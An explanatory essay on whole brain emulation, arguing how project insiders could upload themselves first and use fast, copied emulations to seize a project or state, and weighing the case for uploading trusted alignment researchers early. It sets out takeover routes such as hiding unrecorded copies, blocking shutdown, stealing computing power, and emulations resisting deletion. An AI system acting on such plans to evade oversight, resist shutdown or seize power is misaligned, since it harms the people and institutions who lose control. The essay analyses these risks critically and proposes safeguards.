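# Brain emulation insiders who upload themselves first to seize power

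## How a brain would be emulated and which insiders control the steps

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing a particular person's brain in software, closely enough that the software behaves as that person would. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Neuroscientists have complete wiring maps of a worm and a fruit fly, crude working models of both, and maps of tiny pieces of mouse and human brain. If human emulation becomes possible, one danger is that the people running the project could emulate their own brains first, then use the speed and number of the resulting software people to take control of the project or of a state.

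This danger becomes real once a project has worked up from flies to mice and has a pipeline that its staff expect to work on a human. Its microscopes can image only one brain at a time, and there could be several candidates. The project might have brains in cold storage from people who donated them before they died. A volunteer with a terminal illness might ask to be next. The chief scientist, though healthy, might ask too, arguing that the first software person ought to understand the machinery it runs on. The ministry that funds the project might have its own candidate. Whoever chooses among them decides which person will run on the project's computers.

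*Uploading* means scanning a person's brain and running the result as software. The running software person is an *emulation*, and the biological person whose brain was scanned is the *original*. A *copy* is any further emulation that someone starts from the same scan or from a saved state of a running emulation. An *insider* is anyone whose job gives them control over scanning, software, computers, money or permission, including both the chief executive and the technician with the freezer key.

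The word "emulation" also has a stricter technical sense. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the main recent survey of the field, distinguishes it from simulation. A simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. Similarly, an imitation built from an executive's emails might have the executive's phrasing but not necessarily the executive's aims.

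*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the survey's web version, sets a minimum standard: nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of their connections, a variety of cell types, at least the simplest kind of neuron model, and a clock fine enough to follow individual nerve impulses. Because the standard doesn't require learning, software could meet it and still be unable to form memories, which would make it of little use in a plot to seize power. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a companion essay by Schons, the survey's project lead, sets a higher standard that includes wiring that changes with activity and modulating systems such as hormones. Emulations would have to meet at least this higher standard for insiders to seize power through them.

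### From tissue to running software

Emulation starts with preserving the brain. Technicians flush fixative chemicals through it to lock its structure in place, and they have to begin within minutes of the heart stopping. A team from the preservation company Nectome did this with pigs. Future Timeline (2026) reported that when the team began in time, electron microscopy showed clearly defined synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, and the team could trace neurons in three dimensions. They recovered no brain activity or memory. In *Less Dead*, Nectome announced a version of the procedure for people at the end of life and claimed that a body kept cold would stay stable for hundreds of years.

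If that claim holds, preservation and scanning could be generations apart, and people the preserved person never met could choose whom to scan. A reader of Song raised this worry in *Does preservation make sense before we know how to revive*, fearing that strangers who might not like them would hold a copyable version of their mind.

Next, machines cut the fixed brain into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, and electron microscopes photograph each one. The neuroscientist Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images of a fruit fly's brain, which is the size of a poppy seed, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue with a polymer until the synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. It also lets researchers stain for particular proteins, which mostly don't show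 up in electron microscopy.

Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, producing a connectome, the map of which neuron connects to which. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two into one, and people correct these mistakes by eye. According to Schons, this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is far bigger and has many more branches.

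The connectome does not determine how strongly a given synapse acts, how fast a neuron recovers after firing, or how experience changes either. Even a simple digital neuron has hundreds of such parameters. Modellers have to adjust them until the digital neurons fire like real ones, which requires recordings from living brains.

Last, a computer runs the model and connects it to inputs and outputs. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a program that computes a virtual fly brain's response to what its body senses, moves the body for 15 milliseconds of simulated time, feeds the new sensations back, and repeats. A human emulation would need a similar loop, with a virtual body or at least a channel for language.

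Every known way to map a brain's full wiring at the synapse level works on dead tissue. Such a *destructive scan* kills the person being scanned if they are still alive. Scanners such as fMRI cover a whole living brain but cannot distinguish single neurons. Electrodes and optical microscopes can, but only in small regions. The best optical recordings reach about a million neurons in the mouse, roughly 1% of its brain, and they track activity without mapping every synapse.

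Scanning a brain produces data, and people can load the same data onto as many machines as they can get. Pinheiro (2026) recounts in *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* that within weeks of the publication of a male fly's connectome in September 2026, programmers had put versions of it into video games, trading bots and web browsers. They needed no microscope or second fly. The profile *Whole brain emulation*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives copying and faster running as the reasons emulations might outdo humans.

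### Who holds which step

Zanichelli and colleagues leave ethical and social questions out of their survey, and Schons leaves out risk. But at a meeting summarised in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), Anders Sandberg, co-author of the field's 2008 roadmap, urged researchers to think about security early. No project to emulate a human brain exists, so any account of who would control what has to be inferred from today's mapping projects and from how laboratories and data centres ordinarily work.

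The best example of the division of labour is the mapping of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Scientists at Baylor College of Medicine recorded the tissue's activity while the mouse watched films, according to Neuroscience News' *World’s Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue*. Staff at the Allen Institute then cut it into more than 25,000 slices and photographed them, and a Princeton team reconstructed the neurons. The project took more than 150 scientists and over seven years, according to the US National Institutes of Health's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*, so a lone conspirator could not do the same for a whole human brain.

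Laboratory staff nonetheless have one power that a technician could use alone, which is to swap two specimens. An executive or an ethics board may choose whose brain is emulated, but the slicing machine receives a labelled block of tissue, and the person who looks after the freezer also looks after the labels. Keeping the swap secret would be harder, because a genetic test on a scrap of tissue would expose it and many people handle the scan afterwards.

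Software engineers control what runs and what gets altered. Schons notes that in a 2024 model of fly feeding, most of the virtual brain was switched off so that it would not interfere with the feeding response. Eon's team chose by hand how strongly certain neurons steer the virtual body. Such changes are routine in fly research, but making them to a human emulation would amount to editing a person. One engineer with permission to change the code could do this unless the project required a second person to approve it.

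Computer administrators decide how many copies run and at what *speed-up*, meaning how many hours an emulation experiences per hour of clock time. Starting another copy takes a command and spare machines, and the main obstacle is finding the machines. Schons expects a human-scale model to need roughly a large data centre, so an unauthorised copy would displace other work and somebody would notice. This protection lasts only as long as emulations need that much hardware.

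The difficulty of theft also depends on the stage. The survey's web version puts the raw images of a human brain at 1 to 1.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes) and the memory for a running human-scale model at 1 to 3 petabytes. The finished model is therefore at least 300,000 times smaller than the images. It is the part worth guarding, although it would still be awkward to smuggle out.

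Executives can control emulation without handling tissue or code. They decide the order in which people are emulated, buy the computers, and hire and dismiss the people who control the other steps. Officials grant or refuse permission to scan, and they can classify a project to keep outsiders from learning that it has succeeded. The US intelligence services' research agency has already funded part of this research, the mouse cortex map, though the scientists published the data openly. An executive or minister can give an order alone but needs obedient staff to carry it out.

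An insider who undergoes a destructive scan is dead from the time it begins until someone runs the emulation. Colleagues could leave the brain in the freezer, scan somebody else, or run an altered emulation, and the insider could not stop them. Self-uploading therefore requires either accomplices or a sound official procedure, at least the first time. Once the emulation is running, the insider needs fewer people. Mapping a brain takes a large staff, but running the emulation takes a handful (Eon credits five people with its fly), and starting another copy might take a single administrator.

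Automating proofreading could reduce the number of people whose cooperation an insider needs, and it leaves fewer colleagues who might notice something odd. Proofreading the male fly map took an estimated 44 person-years, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). Schons reports that a neuron-tracing tool from Google cuts such work about eightyfold.

Consolidation could leave fewer institutions in control of the steps. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that specialised research organisations and startups may suit large, integrated projects better than scattered university laboratories, and Schons sketches a "Brain Fab" with imaging, recording and computing in one facility. They are probably right about efficiency, but a Brain Fab would put every step under one management, whereas three institutions shared the mouse cortex project.

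### Where the research stands in late 2026

Most of the figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons. The count for the male fly comes from the Medical Research Council's announcement, which WebWire published as *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Running models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About ten complete maps | A few behaviours in a simulated body |
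| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the female brain; 166,700 in the male brain and nerve cord | Complete for both | Feeding, grooming and steering, with simplified neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | Single regions, such as 50,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.00007% of the brain | Human-scale tests with largely guessed wiring |

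Researchers published the worm's first connectome in 1986 but still cannot emulate the animal. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information to simulate a brain. Schons attributes much of the failure to missing recordings. The worm twists so much as it crawls that the best experiments capture less than a third of its neurons while it moves freely, and only about half when it is held still. The two explanations are compatible, and both are discouraging for human emulation. Recording every neuron in a human brain is far out of reach, so modellers would have to infer how the neurons behave from dead tissue, an approach that Schons calls speculative.

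The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* relayed the account of Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, who presented the company's virtual fly as a complete brain emulation in a body. The company claims much less in its own technical post. Its engineers combined previously published parts, including a fly brain model from work led by one of their team. The walking comes from controllers trained to imitate real flies, the visual input is "decorative" for now, and learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. By Schons's standard this is not yet an emulation of a fly, but Schons thinks a well-validated one could arrive in three to eight years.

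Researchers disagree about how long it will take to map a whole mouse brain. The McGovern Institute cites estimates of another 10 to 15 years, while Schons sees a path to doing it in about five with enough funding. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres, about 2 to 3% of the brain.

The field is also very small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. One of them, Philip Shiu, built the fly feeding model, worked on Eon's virtual fly, owns shares in Eon and co-wrote the survey, which declares his shareholding. These overlapping roles aren't sinister, but they do mean that a first human project would probably draw on a few people who know each other well.

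Work on emulating human brains is at the stage of feasibility tests. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China built the closest thing to a whole-brain model, simulating 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips for about five minutes of biological time. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan at a resolution a million times coarser than the width of a cell. According to Schons, the scan was of an insider, one of the paper's own authors, though the resulting model was not a copy of that scientist.

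Researchers have made nearly all existing synapse-level maps with electron microscopy, which the Allen Institute considers workable for an entire mouse brain but impossible for a human one because of the amount of data. Stanford researchers announced a "digital twin" of the human brain in November 2026, but they have yet to collect the training data, which they plan to gather over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about the twin's usefulness and feasibility.

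Schons expects the first human models to be generic, built from data on many brains because no single brain will provide enough. Reproducing one person's memories and character would be a further, more speculative step. A project could therefore have a working model of a human brain for some time before the choice of whose brain to emulate mattered.

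## The case that the first people uploaded could take control

Once a project can reproduce a particular person, and not just a generic human brain, it matters who that person is. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy point out in *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) that an emulation would begin with its original's memories, personality and values. An insider who wanted power would therefore wake up as software still wanting it, and with abilities that no biological person has. The argument that such an insider could take control has five premises:

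1. An insider can get scanned and running before any binding rules settle who goes first.
2. The project's computers can run many copies of the insider, at more than human speed.
3. The copies all work toward one aim.
4. Their work gives them power over the project, or over a state, before other people respond.
5. Nobody who wants to switch them off is able to.

Writers on emulation mostly accept that an emulation, as software, could run fast and in many copies, but they disagree about how much hardware this would take. Every other premise is contested. An insider may not want to go first, especially if the scan is fatal, and a government may write rules in time. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that emulations would take power by force and that copies of one person would cooperate well. Carl Shulman, however, argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that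 evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Whether anyone could switch the copies off depends on who controls the machines.

The argument fails if any of its five premises is false. If each had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance of all five being true would be about 33%. But they probably aren't independent. A very large speed-up, for example, would help the copies both to outpace a response and to prevent a shutdown, so the chance of all five would be higher than the product of their separate chances. The chance would also be higher for control of a project than for control of a state, which can call on police, soldiers and other people's data centres.

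### How much work the copies could do

The basic quantity is labour:

labour = copies × speed-up × time

100 copies running at 10 times human speed would do 1,000 person-years of work in a year. Mapping a speck of mouse cortex took about 150 scientists seven years, which would be roughly the same amount of work if they had all worked on it full time, though they surely didn't. The copies could do the 44 person-years of proofreading behind the male fly map in about 16 days.

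On a fixed amount of hardware, running more copies means running each one more slowly. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, assumes that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, up to perhaps ten million times human speed. If so, hardware that can run 1,000 copies at human speed can instead run 100 copies at 10 times human speed, or one copy at 1,000 times, and the amount of labour is the same.

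The split between speed and number of copies still makes a difference. A single copy at 1,000 times human speed would live through a thousand years in one calendar year. In *If Uploads Come First*, published in the futurist magazine Extropy (1994), Hanson speculated that emulations might go mad, or lose the ability to learn, after a few hundred or thousand years of experience. Running more copies at a lower speed avoids this, but it is less useful for work that must be done in sequence. Anders Sandberg, writing about AI research in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), guesses that 10,000 people working for one year would probably not beat 1,000 people working for ten. Speed also gives the copies more time to prepare. If a project's board needs a week to convene, copies running at 10 times human speed have ten weeks to plan for the meeting.

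The formula measures work, and doing a lot of work doesn't guarantee power. A thousand person-years of work by copies of one engineer would still be limited by that engineer's talents and blind spots. Hanson notes in his essay that a large family of copies may do badly in trades that reward diverse thinking, and that people learn most of a job by watching co-workers, who at first would be humans working at human speed. Courts, elections and chip factories would not speed up either.

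A group of copies might waste less labour on coordination than a human organisation does. Hanson's talk gives the example of a firm with 341 employees in which every four people have a boss, every four bosses have a boss, and so on up. The top three levels contain 21 managers, who spend much of their time in meetings. One emulation running 21 times faster could do all their jobs without the meetings. In a plot to seize power, this would also reduce the number of leaders who could expose it from 21 to one.

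Copies could also work on making emulation cheaper, which would let the same machines run more copies. Shulman put this into an equation in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a blog post from 2008. Let s be the researcher-years that people and emulations have spent improving the emulation software, h the amount of hardware the project has, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

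ds/dt = h × e(s)

Hardware and efficiency together determine how many researchers are at work. Their work adds to the stock of knowledge, which may raise efficiency. How fast this happens depends on how e responds to s. Suppose, generously, that e rises in proportion to s, and that a project with 1,000 researcher-years behind it has the hardware for 1,000 emulated researchers. Its efficiency would double about every eight months, or every 25 days with ten times the hardware. Each doubling would take longer than the last if efficiency rose more slowly than knowledge, and less time if it rose faster, which would lead to runaway growth.

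Hanson, whom Shulman quotes, expects engineers to find several orders of magnitude of savings easily and then find only small improvements. Shulman replies that a few thousand humans would still be making good progress when emulated engineers became cheaper than human ones, so a workforce many times larger should get much further, even with diminishing returns. This is plausible for improvements that engineers can work out by reasoning alone. But they would have to run new emulation software to find out whether the emulated person stayed sane, and those tests would take machines away from the emulated researchers, an effect that Shulman's equation leaves out.

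### Why an insider would gain more than an outsider

If a rich customer with no role in the project paid to be emulated, the project would control the machines the emulation ran on, set its speed, and know how many copies existed. An insider who was emulated might be able to take control of the machines, change the speed, and make copies without the project knowing.

Insiders can influence who is uploaded, and that choice determines whose aims the labour serves. They may be chosen even without plotting. Shulman argues that once emulations cost less to run than skilled people cost to hire, a project's cheapest way to get more experts on its own system is to run copies of the engineers it already has. New staff would need training, while the emulated engineers would already know the design and could study anything else at high speed. Even an honest project could therefore end up with a workforce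 made up mostly of copies of insiders.

The advantage of going first may also last. Hanson's Extropy essay argues that early emulations would have more experience, lower costs and a track record if scanning a new person costs much more than copying an existing emulation, or if hardware is cheap enough to run the earliest ones very fast. In that case, copies of the first few dozen people might fill nearly all jobs. But Hanson also suggests that many of those people could be patients whose brains were frozen after death, rather than insiders, because a project may find it easier to get legal permission to dissect and experiment on such patients.

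An insider could gain labour without anyone else knowing by running unrecorded copies. A board that believed 10 copies were running when there were 100 would underestimate their labour tenfold, and so see less urgency in responding. Copies would be hard to hide while each one fills a data centre, but if engineers halved the hardware that an emulation needs and few people knew, the freed machines could run unrecorded copies. Hanson thought that covert uploading and copying might happen even under a world government that had banned them.

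Administrators control how much the copies are sped up. They also control how long the copies keep working, because worried colleagues would ask them to shut the copies down. An outsider's emulation would have to get past these administrators, but an emulation of an administrator, or of the person the administrators work for, would face no such obstacle.

Few insiders would have all three advantages. A chief executive can choose who is scanned but may not know how to start a copy, while an administrator can start a copy but can't order a scan. The argument is therefore most convincing for a small group of insiders, or for a small project in which one person does several jobs. It also applies to insiders with good intentions. Anna Salamon's *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* considers whether emulation could help build safe AI.

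### From a large workforce to control

Hanson's essay is the earliest detailed account of how emulation could make people unequal. He assumes that scientists learn to model the small parts of a brain before anyone can write human-level AI, so human minds, in biological or software form, still do most of the valuable work. Emulations could then run at very different speeds and build up very different amounts of experience. Hanson expected this to produce strong hierarchies, perhaps with some emulations as "gods" compared to others. The 2012 talk gives a more prosaic account, in which fast emulations would tend to be older, richer and in charge, and to win arguments.

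Hanson estimated in a talk that the richest individual in a world of emulations might own 3% of everything, compared with 0.02% at the time of the talk. Others would still own 97%, which is far from one person ruling everybody. But this is weak evidence against a seizure of power, because Hanson deliberately describes a competitive economy after the transition has settled down, with many firms and little regulation. An insider would act during the transition, when there might be only one project.

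Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophes, responded to Hanson's book on emulations in a 2016 Scientific American article, *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* Baum argues that if emulations can think much faster than people and be copied repeatedly, a single uploaded brain could become a vast population of very fast thinkers, and humanity would be unlikely to keep up. Hanson had expected biological humans to live comfortably on investment income, but Baum thinks that such clever emulations would find a way to take it, and that humans would die out unless the emulations chose to support them.

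Baum doesn't explain how the emulations would take control, and Hanson's Extropy essay gives some reason to doubt they would try. It compares a revolt by emulations to short people rising up one night to kill the tall. Hanson argues that many groups could seize power if they coordinated, but they rarely try, partly because they live among everyone else and partly because they might be the next victims. He concedes that violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he recommends integrating emulations into ordinary society. A 2016 Econlib critique of Hanson's book questions whether integration would last. It predicts that emulations would develop a radically separate identity within a few of their own generations, which might not take long if they run at high speed.

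Hanson's comparison is much weaker for a single insider's copies than for emulations in general. Short people have no common plan and can't easily make one in secret. Copies of one person begin with identical memories, including of any plan the original made before the scan. At least at the start, they would not have to find each other or test each other's loyalty. They would also have less reason to fear being the next victims, since each of them is, in some sense, the person taking power. Much of the argument depends on whether this unity would survive months of separate experience.

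Shulman approached the question from the opposite direction in *“Evicting” brain emulations*, another post from 2008. In Hanson's economy, emulations who can no longer pay for their hardware lose it and die. Shulman imagines a server farm that runs millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all experts in one programming language. A new language replaces it, copies of Bob offer to do the work for less, and the Alices learn that the owner is about to delete them. If the Alices would resist, their numbers and skill may let them keep the hardware despite the owners' legal rights. If they would accept deletion, somebody has found a way to make emulations extremely obedient, and whoever controls obedient emulations could use them to take over the world.

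Emulations might obey courts and honor contracts, as most people do, but refuse an individual's order to commit a crime. An insider trying to seize power would need emulations that follow such orders, and copies of the insider are the obvious candidates. These copies could also do some of the work for which a coup normally needs human supporters, who might refuse.

The premise that nobody could switch the copies off looks doubtful against a government, because emulations need electricity, cooling and a building, which the police could find. Hanson forecasts that emulations would live in a few giant cities, and Baum points out that a few large bombs could kill them all there. The insiders could therefore seize state power only if officials failed to notice, if officials hesitated because they depended on the copies' work, or if the insiders were officials themselves. Taking over the project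 is easier, because the people with the authority to cut the power may be the insiders or their subordinates.

### Stealing computing power

The copies can do only as much work as their hardware allows, so it matters how they could get more. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the danger is closely connected to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights over processing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if processing time is easy to steal.

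The labour formula helps to explain why. If owners can protect their machines, anyone who wants ten times as many copies has to buy or rent ten times as much hardware. That takes money and willing sellers, and it gives others a chance to notice and buy hardware of their own. If owners can't protect their machines, the first group with a working emulation could multiply its labour on other people's hardware without paying or asking, and a government that saw a rival close to success would have reason to panic. One of the paper's scenarios is titled "The Attacker Always Wins", according to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on a science-fiction forum.

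Eckersley and Sandberg's view of openness also depends on whether projects can secure the computers that run emulations. If they can, publishing the technology makes it safer, presumably because no single group would then have a monopoly on emulations. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, publication may make things worse, since anyone could run the published software on stolen machines. They tentatively favour open science and open-source code because they see some arguments that security is achievable.

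They also think that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual. Sandberg's 2010 post, which summarises a talk he gave with Shulman, sets out the reasoning for AI and applies it to emulations too. If hardware is the last obstacle, the first success will use nearly all the computing that a project can afford, leaving little for further copies. If scientific understanding is the last obstacle, hardware will have kept getting cheaper in the meantime, so a project could run a great many copies as soon as the first one works.

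Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated how many emulations a million dollars would buy by generating 100,000 scenarios with random values for the difficulty of each step. Hardware was the last obstacle in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When hardware came last, a million dollars bought between 0.001 and 1 human-speed emulations. When neuroscience or scanning came last, the results clustered below 1,000 emulations, but the top quarter started at several billion and the top tenth at 10^16. So an insider with $100 million worth of computing would have at most 100 copies if hardware came last, but 50,000 if a million dollars bought 500.

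Sandberg warns that these results mostly reflect the author's own guesses and are sensitive to assumptions about progress in computing. If that progress follows a plain exponential trend instead of levelling off, hardware usually comes last and the surplus is small. The qualitative point is more robust, and Hanson had reached it by 1994, arguing that delay would make the transition more sudden and increase the advantage of the earliest emulations. Baum, however, sees a case for delaying some of the underlying research until people understand the risks better. Which of them is right depends partly on whether people would use the extra years to write rules or only to build more data centres.

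Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the initial population of emulations would then be larger. A project might have hundreds of stored scans by the time it learned how to run one. In Sandberg's model, the risk is greatest if scanning is the last technology to arrive, because a few brains may then serve as templates for very many emulations. But a large store of scans would hinder an insider only if somebody else decided which ones to run.

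The condition about theft protects much less against insiders than against outsiders. In Eckersley and Sandberg's safer world, owners control their computers, but an insider may be the owner or someone the owner has given the passwords. Such a person already has the project's hardware and doesn't need to steal anything. Good security could even help the insider by keeping out anyone who wanted to inspect the copies or shut them down. It would protect the project only if it also restrained the administrators, for example by requiring two people to approve each new copy.

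Enforceable property rights would still limit how far an insider could get. An insider who controlled the project's machines might be able to dominate the project, but would need money or the owners' consent to use other machines. If emulation came early, while one copy still needed a large data centre, the insider might have only a handful of copies, but governments would have had less time to make rules about who is uploaded first. Publishing the project's methods would let rival groups produce their own emulations sooner, which would shorten the insider's lead, but it would not reveal how many copies are running on the project's computers.

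## The case for uploading trusted insiders first

Emulations could run fast and in many copies, which could help an insider seize power but could also help people finish urgent work. Some researchers want to upload carefully chosen insiders early because they fear that someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone has solved *alignment*, the problem of giving an AI aims that are safe for people. AGI here means AI that is not copied from a brain and can do nearly all human cognitive work. Emulated researchers might solve alignment in time if they could do centuries of work in a few years. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy also prefer to upload safety researchers first.

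### Turning a four-year lead into 4,000 years

Salamon made this case in a talk based on joint work with Shulman. The range of aims an AI could have seems to be much larger than the range among animals, and most large-scale changes to the world would kill people. Designing a powerful AI that avoids this therefore requires great precision. An emulation would at least have human values, which makes it a "relatively known quantity". Salamon showed a picture of soldiers marching and conceded that human values have downsides too.

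The talk's main argument concerns arms races. Developers who are racing each other to build AGI have an incentive to skimp on safety, because careful work takes time. A project that is ahead of its rivals can afford some care, and emulation would multiply the time it has:

subjective lead = calendar lead × speed-up

Salamon's example was the nuclear bomb, which the United States had four years before the next country. If a project with a similar lead had emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 years to design safety measures, or 400 years at 100 times human speed.

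Multiplying the calendar lead by the speed-up is correct, but the lead has to be counted from the day the fast emulations start work. At 1,000 times human speed, a project that spent three and a half years of its four-year lead testing and speeding up its first emulation would have 500 subjective years left. The speed-up matters just as much, since at five times human speed the full four years would give only 20 subjective years. Some estimates of realistic speeds are much closer to five than to 1,000.

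Experiments would not speed up along with the researchers. If a computer takes a day to train an AI model, a researcher running at 1,000 times human speed has to wait almost three subjective years for the result. Salamon saw an advantage in this, because emulations that sped up as computers did could keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months, and from the emulations' point of view that decline would stop. Computers that seem slow would help emulations supervise an AI, but they would also hold back any research that depends on trial and error, so most of the 4,000 years would be available only for thinking.

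The project would also have to use its lead to work on safety, and it might not. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946 but went on building bombs. Salamon gave some reasons to expect emulations to be more cautious. They could live forever, which might make them less willing to take risks, and they would already have seen one radical technological change, which might make them take warnings about another more seriously. These guesses are reasonable for an average emulation, but they apply less well to an emulation of someone who wanted power.

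Hanson's worry that very old emulations might go mad applies here too, since nobody has lived for 4,000 years. One remedy in the talk is to save a copy of the emulation when it is most productive and restart from that copy whenever the running emulation begins to feel different. The restarted emulation would remember nothing since the save, so it would have to learn from its predecessor's notes. Salamon remarked that Big Brother could use the same method to keep a person's goals in a particular arrangement.

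Salamon also warned that a single *copy clan* (all the emulations descended from one person's scan) could take over by economic means or by hacking, and might then invent AI that destabilised the world further. The same arithmetic applies to such a clan as to safety researchers.

Emulation would also be an unstable state, because emulated researchers could design AGI, safe or not, faster than biological ones. Salamon thought emulation would probably improve humanity's chances overall, but was least certain whether anyone could make it arrive before AGI. Better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would bring emulation closer, but would also help people build brain-like AI.

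### Running alignment researchers faster

The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, presented a more concrete plan at a Foresight Institute workshop. It was the first he had seen that might produce human emulations before 2040, given unlimited funding. He discussed it with Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the dialogue's organiser in the 2023 online dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*

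The organiser explained that uploading gives people who want AI to go well a third option besides slowing down AI in general or making alignment researchers more productive. They could leave the researchers as they are and run them faster. OpenAI's Superalignment proposal had a similar goal, an automated alignment scientist. But somebody would have to align that scientist before trusting its work, and alignment is the problem it is supposed to solve. An emulated researcher seems to avoid this circularity because it would begin with the aims of a person whom colleagues already know.

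The strength of this guarantee depends on how the project makes the emulation. The organiser asked whether developers could train a large AI model to predict neural activity, much as language models predict words. Other participants thought this would weaken the guarantee, because the model might match a brain in familiar situations while working quite differently, and then behave unpredictably in new ones. If researchers instead collected data on the physical structure that produces a person's thoughts, they could deduce what the brain would do without relying on a trained model's predictions.

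One participant added that experimenters could check whether an emulation's responses had the same causes as a biological brain's. Human minds also tend to go wrong in ways that people recognise.

At best, an emulation is guaranteed to start with the values of the person it copies. This is valuable if the alternative is an AI whose aims nobody understands. But it is no evidence that those values are good, or that the person would behave well with far more power than anyone has had before.

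A more basic problem with the plan is that davidad expects emulations made by any known process to be unable to learn or form memories. They might still be useful if researchers could divide a hard problem into pieces so small that a person who cannot form new memories could solve each one. The idea that hard problems can be divided this way is called *factored cognition*, and davidad was very unsure whether it is true. A commenter gave the example of an emulation of the string theorist Edward Witten, which would still know a great deal of string theory but could not write groundbreaking papers because it could not build new knowledge on top of old.

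By the time of the dialogue, davidad had stopped pursuing uploading, partly because it no longer seemed likely to save the world, even if emulations could learn. Some commenters doubted that faster researchers would be enough. One guessed that a community of ordinary alignment researchers, given a hundred years, would choose a plausible-sounding solution that did not work, and everyone would die. Another thought a hundred years would be enough if the problem could be solved at all. These two disagree about whether researchers can recognise a correct solution, and a speed-up would not help with that. Making the emulations more intelligent might help, but Salamon cautioned that edited brains can quickly become inhuman, and the project would then lose the guarantee it had wanted from starting with human minds.

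Another commenter asked why anyone would adopt what the emulations came up with. The commenter argued that not building powerful AGI would already be a completely effective safety strategy, but the world is not going to follow it. A technical solution might do better, because developers could adopt it without giving up AGI. If some refused, though, the emulations could protect the world only by stopping them. The trusted team would then need power that other people could not resist, as would an insider plotting a coup. An outside observer might find it hard to tell the trusted team from the plotter until afterwards.

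### Who would be uploaded second

If the first group did gain that much power, it is unclear why its members would upload everyone else. An advocate who hopes to be in the first group might reply that they would probably upload many like-minded people next, and would not become a *singleton*, a sole ruling agent. The reply may be sincere, but for several reasons a statement of intent doesn't settle the matter.

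An insider's promise to share power after uploading doesn't show that the insider can be trusted, because a schemer would promise the same thing. If nine candidates in ten are honest and all ten make the promise, it doesn't help listeners identify the tenth. A sincere promise could also fail, because the emulation that has to keep it would be in a very different position from the person who made it. Whether power changes people is an empirical question, and advocates who rely on the promise assume that it wouldn't change this person.

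Even if the first group kept its promise, everyone else would depend on its choices. Like-minded people in the second group would probably agree with the first about who should be in the third. The result could be rule by a circle of friends, which is better than rule by one person but still excludes most of humanity. Choosing candidates for ability could have a similar effect. For example, a project that selected for skill in philosophy would probably end up with a far higher share of atheists than the general population.

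Relying on the first group's good intentions could also encourage a race. People who aren't sure that the group would upload them have a reason to fight for a place in it, and those who fight hardest may not be the safest people to upload first.

Uploading a fairly large and varied group at the start would be a better answer, since the decent members could band together against the others, as people do in ordinary societies. Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate in 20 would abuse power. A group of ten would have a 40% chance of including at least one abuser. A group of 100 would almost certainly include some, but probably only about five, and the other 95 could restrain them. This works only if no member can freely make copies of themselves and so outnumber the other 99.

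### Whether human values are enough

In *3. Uploading*, part of a series on AI and ethics, Roger Dearnaley argues against the assumption that emulations would be safe because they have human values. Joseph Stalin was human, but his values conflicted badly with the interests of the people he ruled. Having human desires is very different from wanting other people to get what they desire. According to Dearnaley, the second is unusual enough to have a special name, love, and even the love of very good parents is not completely selfless. An AI that people could safely trust with absolute power would have no self-interested desires, which would make it more like an angel than a person.

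Dearnaley argues that the laws, police and locks societies use to manage ordinary people would not control an emulation with even mildly superhuman abilities. Dearnaley also argues that competition between emulations would not solve the problem, because one that upgraded itself to an IQ of 1,000 would be as helpless as everybody else against one with Stalin's morals and an IQ of 10,000.

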